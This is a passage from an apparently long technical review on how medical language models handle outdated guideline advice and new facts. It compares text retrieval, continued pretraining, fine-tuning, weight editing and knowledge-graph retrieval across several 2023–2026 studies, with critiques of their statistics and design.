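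| Model | Tools | Accuracy on current advice | Accuracy on historical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% (−1.2) | 30.9% (+3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% (+1.1) | 29.6% (+2.2) |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% (+5.6) | 51.9% (+14.1) |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% (−3.2) | 43.6% (+5.9) |

For someone who wants current advice, the relevant changes range from −3.2 to +5.6 points, and only the 5.6-point gain is larger than the sampling error. The 14-point gain came from questions about what an old guideline said, where GPT-5's initial score was low.

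The scores without tools are higher here than in the earlier table, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both scored about 71%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but leaving out the invalid and "don't know" answers reproduces the higher figures almost exactly. If the scores do exclude those answers, they don't show whether a tool made a model abstain more or less often.

Guan and colleagues blame the limited gains mainly on conflicting sources. In their example, a question about follow-up after treatment for a type of digestive-tract tumour, the model found the right Spanish guideline but also read other documents and answered wrongly. The search record suggests another possible cause. One tool returned only the guideline's abstract, which describes its purpose but gives no follow-up schedule, so the model may have found the right document without seeing the passage it needed.

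### Newer models

The largest test of recent models is *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). Google Research worked with the publisher of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, to compare its December 2025 and September 2026 editions. They found substantive clinical changes in 140 topics and had Gemini write 630 patient scenarios about them. One features a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Older US guidance recommended drugs for people with blood pressure like his only if their risk was at least 10%. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so the advice for him changes from lifestyle measures alone to starting medication.

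Seven Gemini models, from versions 3 to 3.8, each wrote management plans, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans against the revised advice. Without retrieval, an average of 70.9% of plans earned the top grade, and the models often gave superseded recommendations. The paper doesn't report how many failures came from outdated advice rather than other errors. The same models averaged about 77% on 3,200 ordinary scenarios, so new advice seems to lower scores by around six points, though the comparison is rough because the two sets used somewhat different grading instructions.

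Web search raised the average by 4.6 points, similar to the best of the search results for GPT-5. Putting the revised text in the prompt raised it by 15 points. Even then, models don't always apply a revision in full, as *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found with guidelines from the TempoMed series. The Google study covers only Google's smaller models, Flash and Flash Lite, and Gemini models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. Physicians helped calibrate the grader, but on a different set of scenarios.

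Some evidence on larger models comes from MedGUIDE (2025), a benchmark that is now partly out of date. It tests cancer treatment decisions against guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues had experts compare its answer key with the latest guidelines. The key was still right for 92.2% of the questions on liver cancer, but for only 43.8% of those on non-small-cell lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year.

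A model that always gave current advice should therefore score about 44% on the lung cancer questions. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1%. Even if both got every still-valid question right, at least 38% of GPT-5.4's answers and 41% of Gemini's must have matched a key that experts consider outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.6%, so its minimum is only 7%. The models may not give the old advice unprompted, since they may have chosen it only because the current treatment was missing from the options. Still, a higher score on an ageing benchmark can be a sign of more outdated knowledge.

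### Why older advice persists

A training cutoff explains why a model lacks information from later guidelines, but not why accuracy also falls for guidelines and reviews published years before the cutoff. On MedRevQA, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training text ran into 2023.

Vladika et al. and Guan et al. both propose that models give outdated answers because older findings have had more time to spread through news stories, websites and later papers, and so appear more often in training data. This fits the earlier evidence that models recall a fact better the more often it appears in training.

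OLMo 2 allows a partial check because its developers published its training text, a collection of about three trillion tokens called Dolma. Vladika and colleagues used a tool that counts exact word sequences in such collections to look up the title of every review in MedRevQA, then grouped the counts by the review's year. The mean and median counts fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

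The counts show that the imbalance exists, but not that it causes stale answers. Nobody checked whether OLMo gave the old verdict more often on questions where the old review had more mentions. Cochrane usually keeps the same title when it updates a review, so a count of the title mixes mentions of the old and new versions. OLMo, the one model whose training text the researchers could search, also had the lowest share of outdated answers in the study.

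The TempoMed results complicate the explanation further, because models did much better on the newer edition of a guideline than on the older one. They also tended to give the newer advice even when the question asked about the older edition. If only repetition mattered, they should know the 2022 obesity guideline better than the 2024 one. Chat models may learn in later training to answer with whatever seems most current, and the wording of the answer options may also have helped them. Repetition still reasonably explains why recently changed advice is harder for models than advice that changed long ago, but it doesn't predict which version of a particular recommendation a model will give.

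### What undated literature would teach a model

If repetition does drive staleness, continued pretraining on a large body of medical papers could reinforce old advice as easily as replace it. Suppose that, in the new training text, some sentence about aspirin for people in their fifties continues with the 2016 advice 30 times and with the 2022 advice three times. If the model gives the old continuation a probability of p and the new one 1 − p, these sentences add the following to the training loss:

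> L = −30 log p − 3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 30/33, or about 0.91, which makes the outdated advice ten times as likely as the current advice. A chat system that always picked the most likely continuation would give the outdated advice every time. Training longer on the same papers wouldn't help, because the ratio of outdated to current advice in them stays the same.

In real training, the surrounding words also affect the model's prediction. One possible fix is therefore to put the publication date at the start of every document, so that the model could learn a separate probability for each year. The TempoMed results give some reason to doubt this would work, because the models in that study made poor use of the year in the question. But their developers may not have trained them to use it, so the results don't rule the idea out.

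Developers could also change the ratio by removing superseded documents or repeating new ones. In the aspirin example, the model would favour the 2022 advice only after training on it more than 30 times, or after the developer had removed most of the older sentences. Superseded Cochrane reviews are fairly easy to remove because each update replaces an identifiable earlier version. Old advice mentioned in passing in ordinary papers is much harder to remove, because journals don't withdraw a paper when a later guideline contradicts one of its sentences.

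## When a fact is newer than the model, which method teaches it better?

A fact from after the training cutoff gives a cleaner test than the aspirin advice, because the weights usually hold no older version reinforced by years of repetition. Four studies compare ways of supplying such facts. Their main comparisons use models with four to eight billion weights. All four retrieve text, so none tests graph retrieval, and only the two that use news events include continued pretraining.

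### Events from late 2023

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic comparisons of continued pretraining and text retrieval in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They tested both methods on the same questions, using three models with seven billion weights each: Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions. For continued pretraining, they split Wikipedia articles into pieces of 256 tokens and trained on them for up to five passes. For retrieval, they searched the same articles and put up to five passages in the prompt.

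Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of academic exams, and covered subjects the models had already been trained on. On 135 anatomy questions, Mistral scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after continued pretraining and 68.1% with text retrieval. Across five subjects, with and without worked examples in the prompt, retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons.

These figures are slightly biased toward retrieval because the anatomy scores are for whichever number of passages did best on the test itself. With other numbers of passages, Mistral scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, still ahead of continued pretraining. Orca 2 fell to 58.5% with four passages, below its closed-book score of 60.7%.

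To test the models on new facts, the researchers had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages about US events between August and November 2023, after the models' cutoffs. They checked the questions by hand and kept 910. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Closed-book | Text retrieval | Continued pretraining, original text | Continued pretraining, ten paraphrases | Ten paraphrases plus text retrieval |
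|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the articles as written barely helped Mistral and pushed Llama 2 below chance. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage worked better, and accuracy rose with every paraphrase added, which fits the other evidence that a model needs training on several phrasings of a fact to learn it. Retrieval was still 19 to 31 percentage points more accurate.

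Part of that lead comes from how GPT-4 wrote the questions. Each one has a passage in the collection that contains its answer and probably shares its vocabulary, which made the search easy. A patient's question about a new drug may share almost no words with the paper that answers it. Ten paraphrases are also few compared with the 40 copies that Abonizio and colleagues used.

### Events from 2024

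Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, repeated this comparison with more than 10,000 questions on events of 2024 and added supervised fine-tuning. They again used seven-billion-parameter models whose training ended before 2024. Mistral's accuracy was 0.276 closed-book, 0.320 after continued pretraining, 0.654 with text retrieval and 0.813 after supervised fine-tuning. The methods ranked in the same order for the two Llama models, with gains of 5 to 7 points from continued pretraining and about 40 from retrieval.

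The figure for supervised fine-tuning overstates how well training teaches new facts. The researchers cut the event descriptions into 200-token passages and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every passage. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so a model could have practised on a question about the same passage as a test question, and passages that short contain few facts to ask about. The result applies when somebody has already written questions and answers about every new event, which is seldom true of new medical evidence.

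Supervised training also teaches a model the format of the test. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options and no recent events, supervised training raised Mistral's accuracy in biology from 0.353 to 0.801, while retrieval reached 0.602. Such large gains on old knowledge suggest that a good part of the improvement on 2024 events came from learning to pick the right option.

However, Yang and colleagues gave continued pretraining a weak test. They used modestly sized LoRA adapters and no paraphrases. They split the articles into 1,000-token chunks that overlapped by 200 tokens, but their common training settings cut every sequence off at 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the model read only about three eighths of the text. Doll and colleagues trained on far more text, and ratings of their models' factual accuracy were still rising at the end.

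More extensive continued pretraining would probably narrow the gap to retrieval, but it might not close it, since Öncel and colleagues used billions of tokens and still saw only modest gains on new events.

The questions are also easier for retrieval than their "multi-hop" label implies. Answering them requires combining two facts, but both facts came from one short passage. The test therefore provides little evidence about linking two documents, where a knowledge graph should have an advantage.

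### Current cancer guidelines

The study of MedGUIDE's ageing answer key focused mainly on training. Huang and colleagues updated Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, using the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's 2026 guidelines. They then tested it on SEER-Bench, their own set of 1,992 cases from the US cancer registry programme SEER, covering 16 cancer types. Each case describes a patient and asks for the cancer's stage or one of the three parts that determine it: tumour extent, spread to lymph nodes and spread to distant organs.

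The researchers chose what to teach by prompting the model to judge whether each current recommendation was correct. When it judged one incorrect, they prompted it for an alternative and used that as a wrong answer in a training item. All the training therefore targeted the model's errors. The alternative did not have to match any earlier guideline, so the training corrected both outdated and invented answers without distinguishing between them.

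Gemini 3.1 Pro turned this material into 2,530 items in each of four formats. The extended matching question, a format used in medical exams, worked best. Each question gives one list of possible answers for several patients, 2.7 on average, and the model has to choose an answer for each patient. For example, the guideline for metastatic lung cancer with a HER2 mutation now includes zongertinib as a first treatment, where it used to list only general systemic therapy. A matching question could pair such a patient with a similar one whose recommended treatment has not changed, so that the model has to learn which patients the new rule covers.

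How patients are grouped seems to matter. The researchers expanded the single-patient formats until they contained as many patient decisions as the matching questions, which took about 2.7 times as much training text. The expanded formats still scored lower, at 62.2% to 63.4%. Matching questions that mixed patients from unrelated topics scored 62.5%.

The table compares methods by stage accuracy, by the share of cases in which both the stage and the reasoning were right, and by score on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional uses real chats with clinicians on many subjects, so it shows whether an update damaged the model's general medical ability.

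| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Text retrieval, basic | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Text retrieval, CARE | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |
| Knowledge editing, RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |

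CARE trains an extra component to compress what it retrieves. AlphaEdit changes weights directly, while RECIPE stores new facts as short learned prompts. With 1,992 cases, the margin of error on a difference is about three points, so neither form of retrieval clearly improved staging. RECIPE nearly matched supervised fine-tuning on the answer but not on the reasoning. Both editing methods cut the model's HealthBench Professional score by more than half.

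Retrieval lowered that score too. The basic version always added three passages and told the model to answer from them. That instruction would hurt the model's answers in chats unrelated to the passages, though Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A system that retrieved only when a question needed it might avoid most of the loss.

It is harder to tell how much of the staging gain comes from *new* knowledge. The registry data cover diagnoses up to 2023, and the answer key comes from the recorded stage, so physicians had to remove any case that later rules would classify differently. Matching questions raised accuracy by 7.9 points where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and by 6.3 points on most of the other cases. Much of the gain therefore looks like a general improvement in staging.

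The lung cancer results are more direct evidence of updating. Accuracy on the SEER-Bench cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, and agreement with MedGUIDE's largely outdated lung cancer key fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Both changes are consistent with the model giving fewer outdated answers.

Huang and colleagues also report a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B, but it can't count as confirmation. All 18 staging figures for Llama are exactly 0.4 points above the corresponding Qwen figures, which two different models would not produce. The paper's significance tests also give Llama a gap of 2.8 points between matching and multiple-select questions, but its table of scores gives 3.1. The Llama table probably contains errors, which is a reason for some caution about the other results. Runs on Qwen3 models of other sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, look more independent. In these, matching questions added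 between 6.3 and 9.1 points, but the researchers did not repeat retrieval or editing on these models.

### Recalling a new trial result and using it

The widest comparison of updating methods, *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), is also about cancer. It tested 12 methods on five models, two of them medical, using 283 trial results published from 2025 onwards. The results came from HemOnc.org, a curated database that records which of two treatments did better, for which condition, in which setting and by which measure. Each entry resembles a knowledge-graph edge with qualifiers, but for retrieval the researchers searched the abstracts of the supporting trials.

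They delivered the results in 48 weekly batches and asked about each result in several ways. The original question asks whether treatment A is superior to B, inferior or no different. Others paraphrase it, swap the two treatments, ask for a free-text comparison, or ask which treatment the model would recommend, with no mention of the comparison. The table gives the average change in percentage points from each model's starting score, calculated from the published results for the five models.

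| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Treatments swapped | Free-text comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval by keyword (BM25) | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SEEKR) | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Knowledge editing, separate memory (MEMOIR) | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Knowledge editing, changed weights (MEMIT) | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
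| Correct abstract placed in prompt | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +18.8 | +39.8 |
| Correct comparison placed in prompt | +59.6 | +53.2 | +16.1 | +19.7 | +33.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning easily beat the retrieval systems at recall, but the original question was also the training question, so the 64-point gain partly measures repetition. The gain shrank as the wording moved away from the training text. It disappeared when the model had to apply the result, which is the test closest to what a clinician would ask (last column). Li and Goyal found the same with continued pretraining.

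The models could apply the results when given the correct abstract, improving by about 40 points on recommendations. The last row is closest to graph retrieval, because a perfect lookup in a curated graph would return much the same thing. Its one-line verdict did far better than the abstract on the original question and its paraphrase, presumably because it is easier to read an answer from a verdict than from a summary of a trial.

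Real searches gained far less than the 27.6 points gained from a correct abstract. Keyword search put the right abstract among its top three results only about 40% of the time, and it gained about 11 points on the original question, which is 40% of 27.6. It gained nothing on any other wording, so it probably found the right abstract even less often there. Embedding search gained nothing on any question, and letting the model plan its own searches did not help much either. These models are small, and larger ones may search and read better.

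Ovadia and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with retrieval far ahead of training. The simplest explanation is that searches found the right passage for their questions but not for those about the cancer trials. Retrieval teaches a new fact well if the search finds it, but training a small model on the fact works better if questions will be worded roughly as they were in training.

Thede and colleagues also measured what each method cost:

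- **Earlier updates.** SEEKR, which replays old examples during each update, gained 51 points on the newest batch but kept only 30 on earlier ones. MEMOIR went from 47 to 17.
- **Neighbouring facts.** MEMIT lowered scores on unrelated cancer questions by 27 points on average. Fine-tuning had almost no effect on four of the models but cost the fifth, a medical version of Llama 3, between 21 and 31 points.
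- **General abilities.** Fine-tuning reduced these by roughly 4% to 6%, MEMIT by 26% to 39% and AlphaEdit by 53% to 82%. Retrieval does not change the weights, so it cost nothing.

Directly editing a model's weights did badly in both cancer studies, even though it seems well suited to correcting a single outdated recommendation. Thede and colleagues attribute the damage to interference that builds up over successive edits. Two gentler editing methods, GRACE and IKE, left the models intact and gained around 50 points on the original question, but gained nothing on a paraphrase. A model edited this way would give the new advice only to people who worded the question as expected.

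### Retrieval on top of training

The two methods can be combined, and the evidence suggests that retrieval still helps a retrained model. On the 2023 events, adding retrieval to the Mistral model trained on paraphrases raised its accuracy from 58.8% to 83.0%. But plain Mistral with retrieval scored 87.5%, so the training had made the model slightly worse at using the retrieved text. The same happened with Llama 2 and Orca 2. On the MMLU subjects, retrained models with retrieval beat plain models with retrieval in 8 of 30 comparisons, tied in 5 and did worse in 17. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining may erode other abilities, which further fine-tuning might restore.

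In the trial-result study, medical training had no clear effect in either direction. With the correct abstract in the prompt, MedGemma gained 27.4 points on the original question, and its base model, Gemma 3, gained 27.7. On recommendations, MedGemma gained 35.6 and Gemma 3 gained 43.4. The models started from different scores, so the gap on recommendations may mean little, but nothing here suggests that medical training helps a model use evidence better.

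How to divide effort between the two is the subject of a study by Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They also built searchable collections of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. Across nine tests, none of them medical, they fitted this formula for the loss:

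> L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable collection. P is the loss without retrieval, and the other letters are constants fitted to each test. Everything after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval, which varies with the model's size and amount of training.

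Because the benefit grows logarithmically with the size of the collection, most of it comes early. The best fit for η was a million, the largest value the researchers allowed. At that value, a collection of 20 billion tokens gives only about a fifth more benefit than one of 1 billion. In the measurements, a collection with one token per weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain. For a medical system, this suggests that a modest, well-chosen collection may help nearly as much as a vast one.

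Singh and colleagues also worked out when a token helps more in the searchable collection than in the training text. Below about five training tokens per weight, more training was the better use of text, while above that, each token in the collection replaced more than one token of training. The total benefit of retrieval still shrank as models grew when measured by the probability a model gave to the correct answer. But on the six multiple-choice tests, larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. Accuracy matters more here because patients are affected by the answer, not its probability, and it favours using both methods.

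Retrieving a document still helped after a model had trained on it. For the larger models, searching text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching unseen text. A hospital that trained a model on its guidelines would therefore still have good reason to have the model retrieve them.

These results may not apply to new medical facts. The tests mostly cover stable knowledge such as school science, where an unseen document adds little new information, whereas a drug approved last month appears nowhere in older text. The models also had at most 150 training tokens per weight, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3.1 8B, so applying the formula to a model in use today would mean extrapolating far beyond the tested range.

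## When does a knowledge graph improve medical answers, and when does it add nothing?

Several studies report large gains from graph retrieval, but most compared a model that had a knowledge graph with the same model answering closed-book. That comparison shows whether the retrieved facts helped, but not whether a graph was the best source for them, since passages from papers might have helped as much.

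### Gains over a closed-book model

Soman and colleagues tested KG-RAG, the pipeline built on the SPOKE graph, with 311 true-or-false questions and 306 five-option multiple-choice questions. They drew the questions from other biomedical databases, and experts reviewed them. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | True/false, closed-book | True/false, KG-RAG | Multiple choice, closed-book | Multiple choice, KG-RAG |
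|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89 | 94 | 31 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 95 | 63 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 95 | 68 | 74 |

The paper's headline figure, a 71% boost for Llama 2, is a relative increase from 31% to 53%. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 gained 22 points, GPT-3.5 16 and GPT-4 6, so the weaker models improved more. With 306 questions, the margin of error on a difference is about seven points, so GPT-4's gain could be chance.

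Soman and colleagues also found that GPT-4 with KG-RAG scored five points below GPT-3.5 with KG-RAG, and they suggest that GPT-3.5 may rely more on its prompt. However, the gap is about 15 answers, which is within sampling error. Their significance test treated 1,000 random resamples of the questions as 1,000 observations, but resampling the same questions adds no new evidence.

The study compared KG-RAG with closed-book models and two other ways of searching SPOKE. One was the model-written queries described earlier. The other was a "full-text index" which, despite the label, searches only the names of nodes in the graph. It found the right facts for 61 of 100 test questions. The study did not test retrieval of passages from papers.

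The same is true of *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2026). Its system, BTE-RAG, sends each query to BioThings Explorer, a service that consults 61 biomedical sources and returns triples labelled with their source, instead of relying on a single stored graph. In principle, a correction in one of those sources can reach an answer without anyone rebuilding a graph, though Joy and Su ran their tests on saved copies of the results.

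Three sets of questions were based on DrugMechDB, a hand-curated collection of drug mechanisms. Answers to the gene questions had to give the exact name. In the other two sets, an answer counted as a near match if the similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's was at least 0.90.

| Question | Number | GPT-4o mini, closed-book | GPT-4o mini, BTE-RAG | GPT-4o, closed-book | GPT-4o, BTE-RAG |
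|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene matters most in how drug X treats disease Y? | 798 | 51.0% | 75.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Which biochemical does drug X affect in treating disease Y? | 201 | 13.9% | 25.4% | 14.9% | 26.4% |
| Which drug treats disease Y by acting on process P? | 842 | 13.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 17.1% |

Joy and Su report how many answers retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong, which Klila and colleagues did not do in their UMLS experiment. On the gene questions, retrieval corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's answers and made 47 wrong. For GPT-4o, it corrected 119 and made 49 wrong. Both splits are far too uneven to be chance, but GPT-4o, the stronger model, lost one right answer for every 2.4 it gained.

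On the third set, retrieval made almost no difference. When Joy and Su examined the cases where retrieval made GPT-4o mini's answers worse, they mostly found relevant facts buried among vaguer ones, or links missing from the databases. The answer key may also be too narrow, because it accepts only one drug even when several can treat the same disease through the same process.

Two design choices made retrieval from the graph easier. Joy and Su supplied the database identifiers of the drugs and diseases in each question, so the software did not have to match names to nodes. They also wrote a query template for each question set, so the software fetched genes when the answer was a gene. In a separate check, automatic name recognition found every entity in 89% to 99% of questions, depending on the set, but they did not run the whole system with it.

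Access to databases doesn't guarantee better answers either. Joy and Su also tested GeneGPT, which lets the model query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information itself. On the gene questions, GPT-4o scored 69.8% closed-book and between 42.7% and 44.0% with the two versions of GeneGPT.

### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

*Graph-Based Retriever Captures the Long Tail of Biomedical Knowledge* (Delile, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares a graph with ordinary text search, which can let heavily studied topics crowd out others. More than 84,000 cancer articles mention EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs, so a search for passages similar to a question about drug targets may return many passages about EGFR and none about a target discovered last year.

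Their retriever returns sentences, as text retrieval does, but uses the graph as an index to find them. Software recognises the genes, diseases and chemicals in each sentence and files the sentence under the matching node or edge. When a question arrives, the retriever takes a few sentences from each relevant node and edge in turn, preferring recent or highly cited papers. A rarely studied gene therefore gets about as many sentences in the results as a heavily studied one.

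Delile and colleagues compared graph retrieval with embedding search on 86,166 PubMed abstracts, asking "What are the known drug targets for treating" each of eight diseases. They counted how many relevant papers each method found, where relevant meant that experts had tagged the paper with both the disease and at least one gene. In the first 250 sentences retrieved, the graph method found 43% of these papers and embedding search found 17%. With only 50 sentences returned, a hybrid that averaged the two rankings found about twice as many as the graph alone.

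This evidence for graphs is weaker than it looks. A paper counted as relevant if experts had linked it to the disease and a gene, which is close to how the graph selects sentences. Only the graph method favored recent and much-cited papers, so some of its lead may come from that ranking, which a text search could also use. Each question named a single disease, so the test did not involve following links across several steps. Delile and colleagues tested only retrieval and did not have a model write answers.

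*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compared several graph systems with text retrieval on a wider range of questions, including a medical set. For simple factual questions, one passage usually contained the evidence, and the graph added related but redundant material. The graph systems did better as questions became more complex and required facts from distant parts of the collection. On open-ended writing tasks, one graph system retrieved 83.1% of the evidence, more than text retrieval did, but text retrieval returned more relevant material overall. Both comparisons again measure only retrieval.

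### The same pipeline with known facts and invented ones

A knowledge graph can only help a model that doesn't already know the fact. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this by keeping the software fixed and varying whether the models could already have learned the answer. They both build samyama-graph, the database software used in the test.

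Mandarapu and Kunkunuru began with PrimeKG, MedQA and four OpenAI models ranging from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. The simple method was a one-hop lookup from the nodes closest in meaning to the question. In the agent method, GPT-4.1 wrote a database query and could correct it up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. All four models received the same retrieved facts, so the results don't depend on how well each model writes queries.

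| Model | Closed-book | Simple graph retrieval | Agent graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% (−2.0) | 72.7% (+1.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% (−3.4) | 82.0% (−0.7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% (+0.7) | 90.0% (+0.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% (−1.4) | 92.0% (−0.7) |

The scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, on which the largest change, 3.4 points, is five answers. A second full run also showed no clear effect, with changes of up to 5.5 points. In an earlier pilot, the graph appeared to raise weak models' scores by 25 points and lower strong models' scores by 12.5. The pilot had eight questions, so each was worth 12.5 points, and the pattern disappeared in the larger test.

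The agent's queries returned at least one result for 82% of the questions. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru describe these queries as successful and correct, but a query can return something irrelevant to the question. In one example they give, the agent retrieved the right first-line antibiotics for a patient with diphtheria. This is textbook knowledge, so a model that scores about 90% on MedQA could probably answer correctly without the graph.

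They then built a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, which no model could have read about, and wrote 150 four-option questions from it. The four models scored between 21.3% and 23.3% closed-book, about what guessing would give, and between 98.7% and 100% with the agent method. The average gain was 76.6 points across three randomly generated versions of the graph.

One test put both textbook and invented facts in the same graph. On 24 textbook pairings of a disease with its drug, every model scored 100% with or without the graph. On 80 invented facts, the models scored 100% with the graph and between 22.5% and 32.5% without it. A short program that looked up answers with a fixed query and no language model also scored 100% on both sets, so the graph lookup alone was enough for questions this simple.

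Text retrieval was as accurate as the graph in a test on 40 more invented facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote source documents for the facts and asked two questions about each one. GPT-type models got 20% right closed-book and 100% with the relevant passage in the prompt. They also got 100% when the agent first extracted the facts from the documents into the graph. The graph did save money, because text retrieval needed 80 model calls, one for each question, and the graph needed only 40. With the graph, the second question about a fact required only a lookup. A system whose users rarely ask about the same fact twice would save little.

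The test was easier for both methods than real use would be. The researchers put the right passage in the prompt, so neither method depended on search, whereas keyword search often missed the right passage in the cancer trial study by Thede and colleagues. The agent also made no mistakes that affected an answer when it extracted facts from documents written for the study, but GPT-4o mini made many errors when Nishida and colleagues gave it real PubMed abstracts.

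### New drugs whose names give them away

Invented facts are an extreme case, so Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested the models on real ones. They took 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models' training cutoffs, and asked which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. Closed-book, the models answered about 84% of the questions correctly.

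Their explanation is that a drug's name can hint at its use, because the international naming system gives drugs of the same class a shared ending. The ending "-penem" marks a family of antibiotics, so a drug with that ending is the natural choice for a urinary infection. The ending "-trelvir" marks an antiviral of the type used against COVID-19, and among the 13 drugs, "-drostat" pointed to high blood pressure. A model that has learned these endings can pick the right option without having read anything about the drug.

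The exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for blastic plasmacytoid dendritic cell neoplasm, a rare blood cancer. The ending "-mab" shows that the drug is an antibody, but antibodies treat many diseases, from asthma to cancer, and nothing else in the name points to this one. The models chose it in one of 12 closed-book trials. Guessing among four options would succeed about three times in 12, so the result is consistent with the models not knowing the answer. Both the agent and the fixed lookup found the drug in the graph and answered correctly.

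But names can't explain all of the other results. The models linked tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, in about 83% of test trials, and navepegritide to achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, in about half. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call these names nominally opaque but still credit the models with inferring the drugs' uses. A simpler explanation is that the models may have read about the drugs' clinical trials, which run for years before approval. Testing invented drug names with real endings would separate the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

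The 84% is also weak evidence of how well a model would answer the questions doctors and patients ask about a new drug. Choosing a name from a list is easier than producing one, and knowing the name does not mean knowing the dose, the side effects or which patients should avoid the drug. A model would need a graph or a document for those facts.

### How far the result extends

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph raises accuracy only if the model neither learned the deciding fact in training nor can work it out. The experiments with invented facts are very strong evidence that a graph helps in that case, since a gain of 76 points on 150 questions can't be chance. The finding that PrimeKG adds nothing on MedQA is less certain. The margin of error on the difference between two scores near 80% on 150 questions is about nine points, so the study could have missed a gain of four or five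 points. Still, a large gain is unlikely, since QA-GNN also failed to gain from UMLS graphs on the same exam.

The paper goes further and argues that facts in public graphs are redundant because they were already in the models' training data. But whether a fact is well known seems to matter more than whether it is public. DrugMechDB and the sources behind BioThings Explorer are public, yet GPT-4o missed 30% of the gene questions closed-book and did better with retrieval. Public facts may be obscure, and a model may be unable to use a fact that was in its training data. MedQA tests common textbook knowledge, so a graph has little to add there.

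The experiments also tested only facts that were in every textbook or in none, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru name a graded test as future work. Advice that has changed falls between these extremes because the model has learned an answer that is now wrong. Supplying the 2022 aspirin advice could create a knowledge conflict, which never happened with a fictional drug.

The authors have a commercial interest in knowledge graphs, which makes their finding of no gain on a standard exam more credible. Their recommendation to use graphs for private and recent data warrants more caution, because it favours their own product and they have not yet tested it on a real hospital's data. They have released the code, so others can check both claims.

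### Specialised tools against general models

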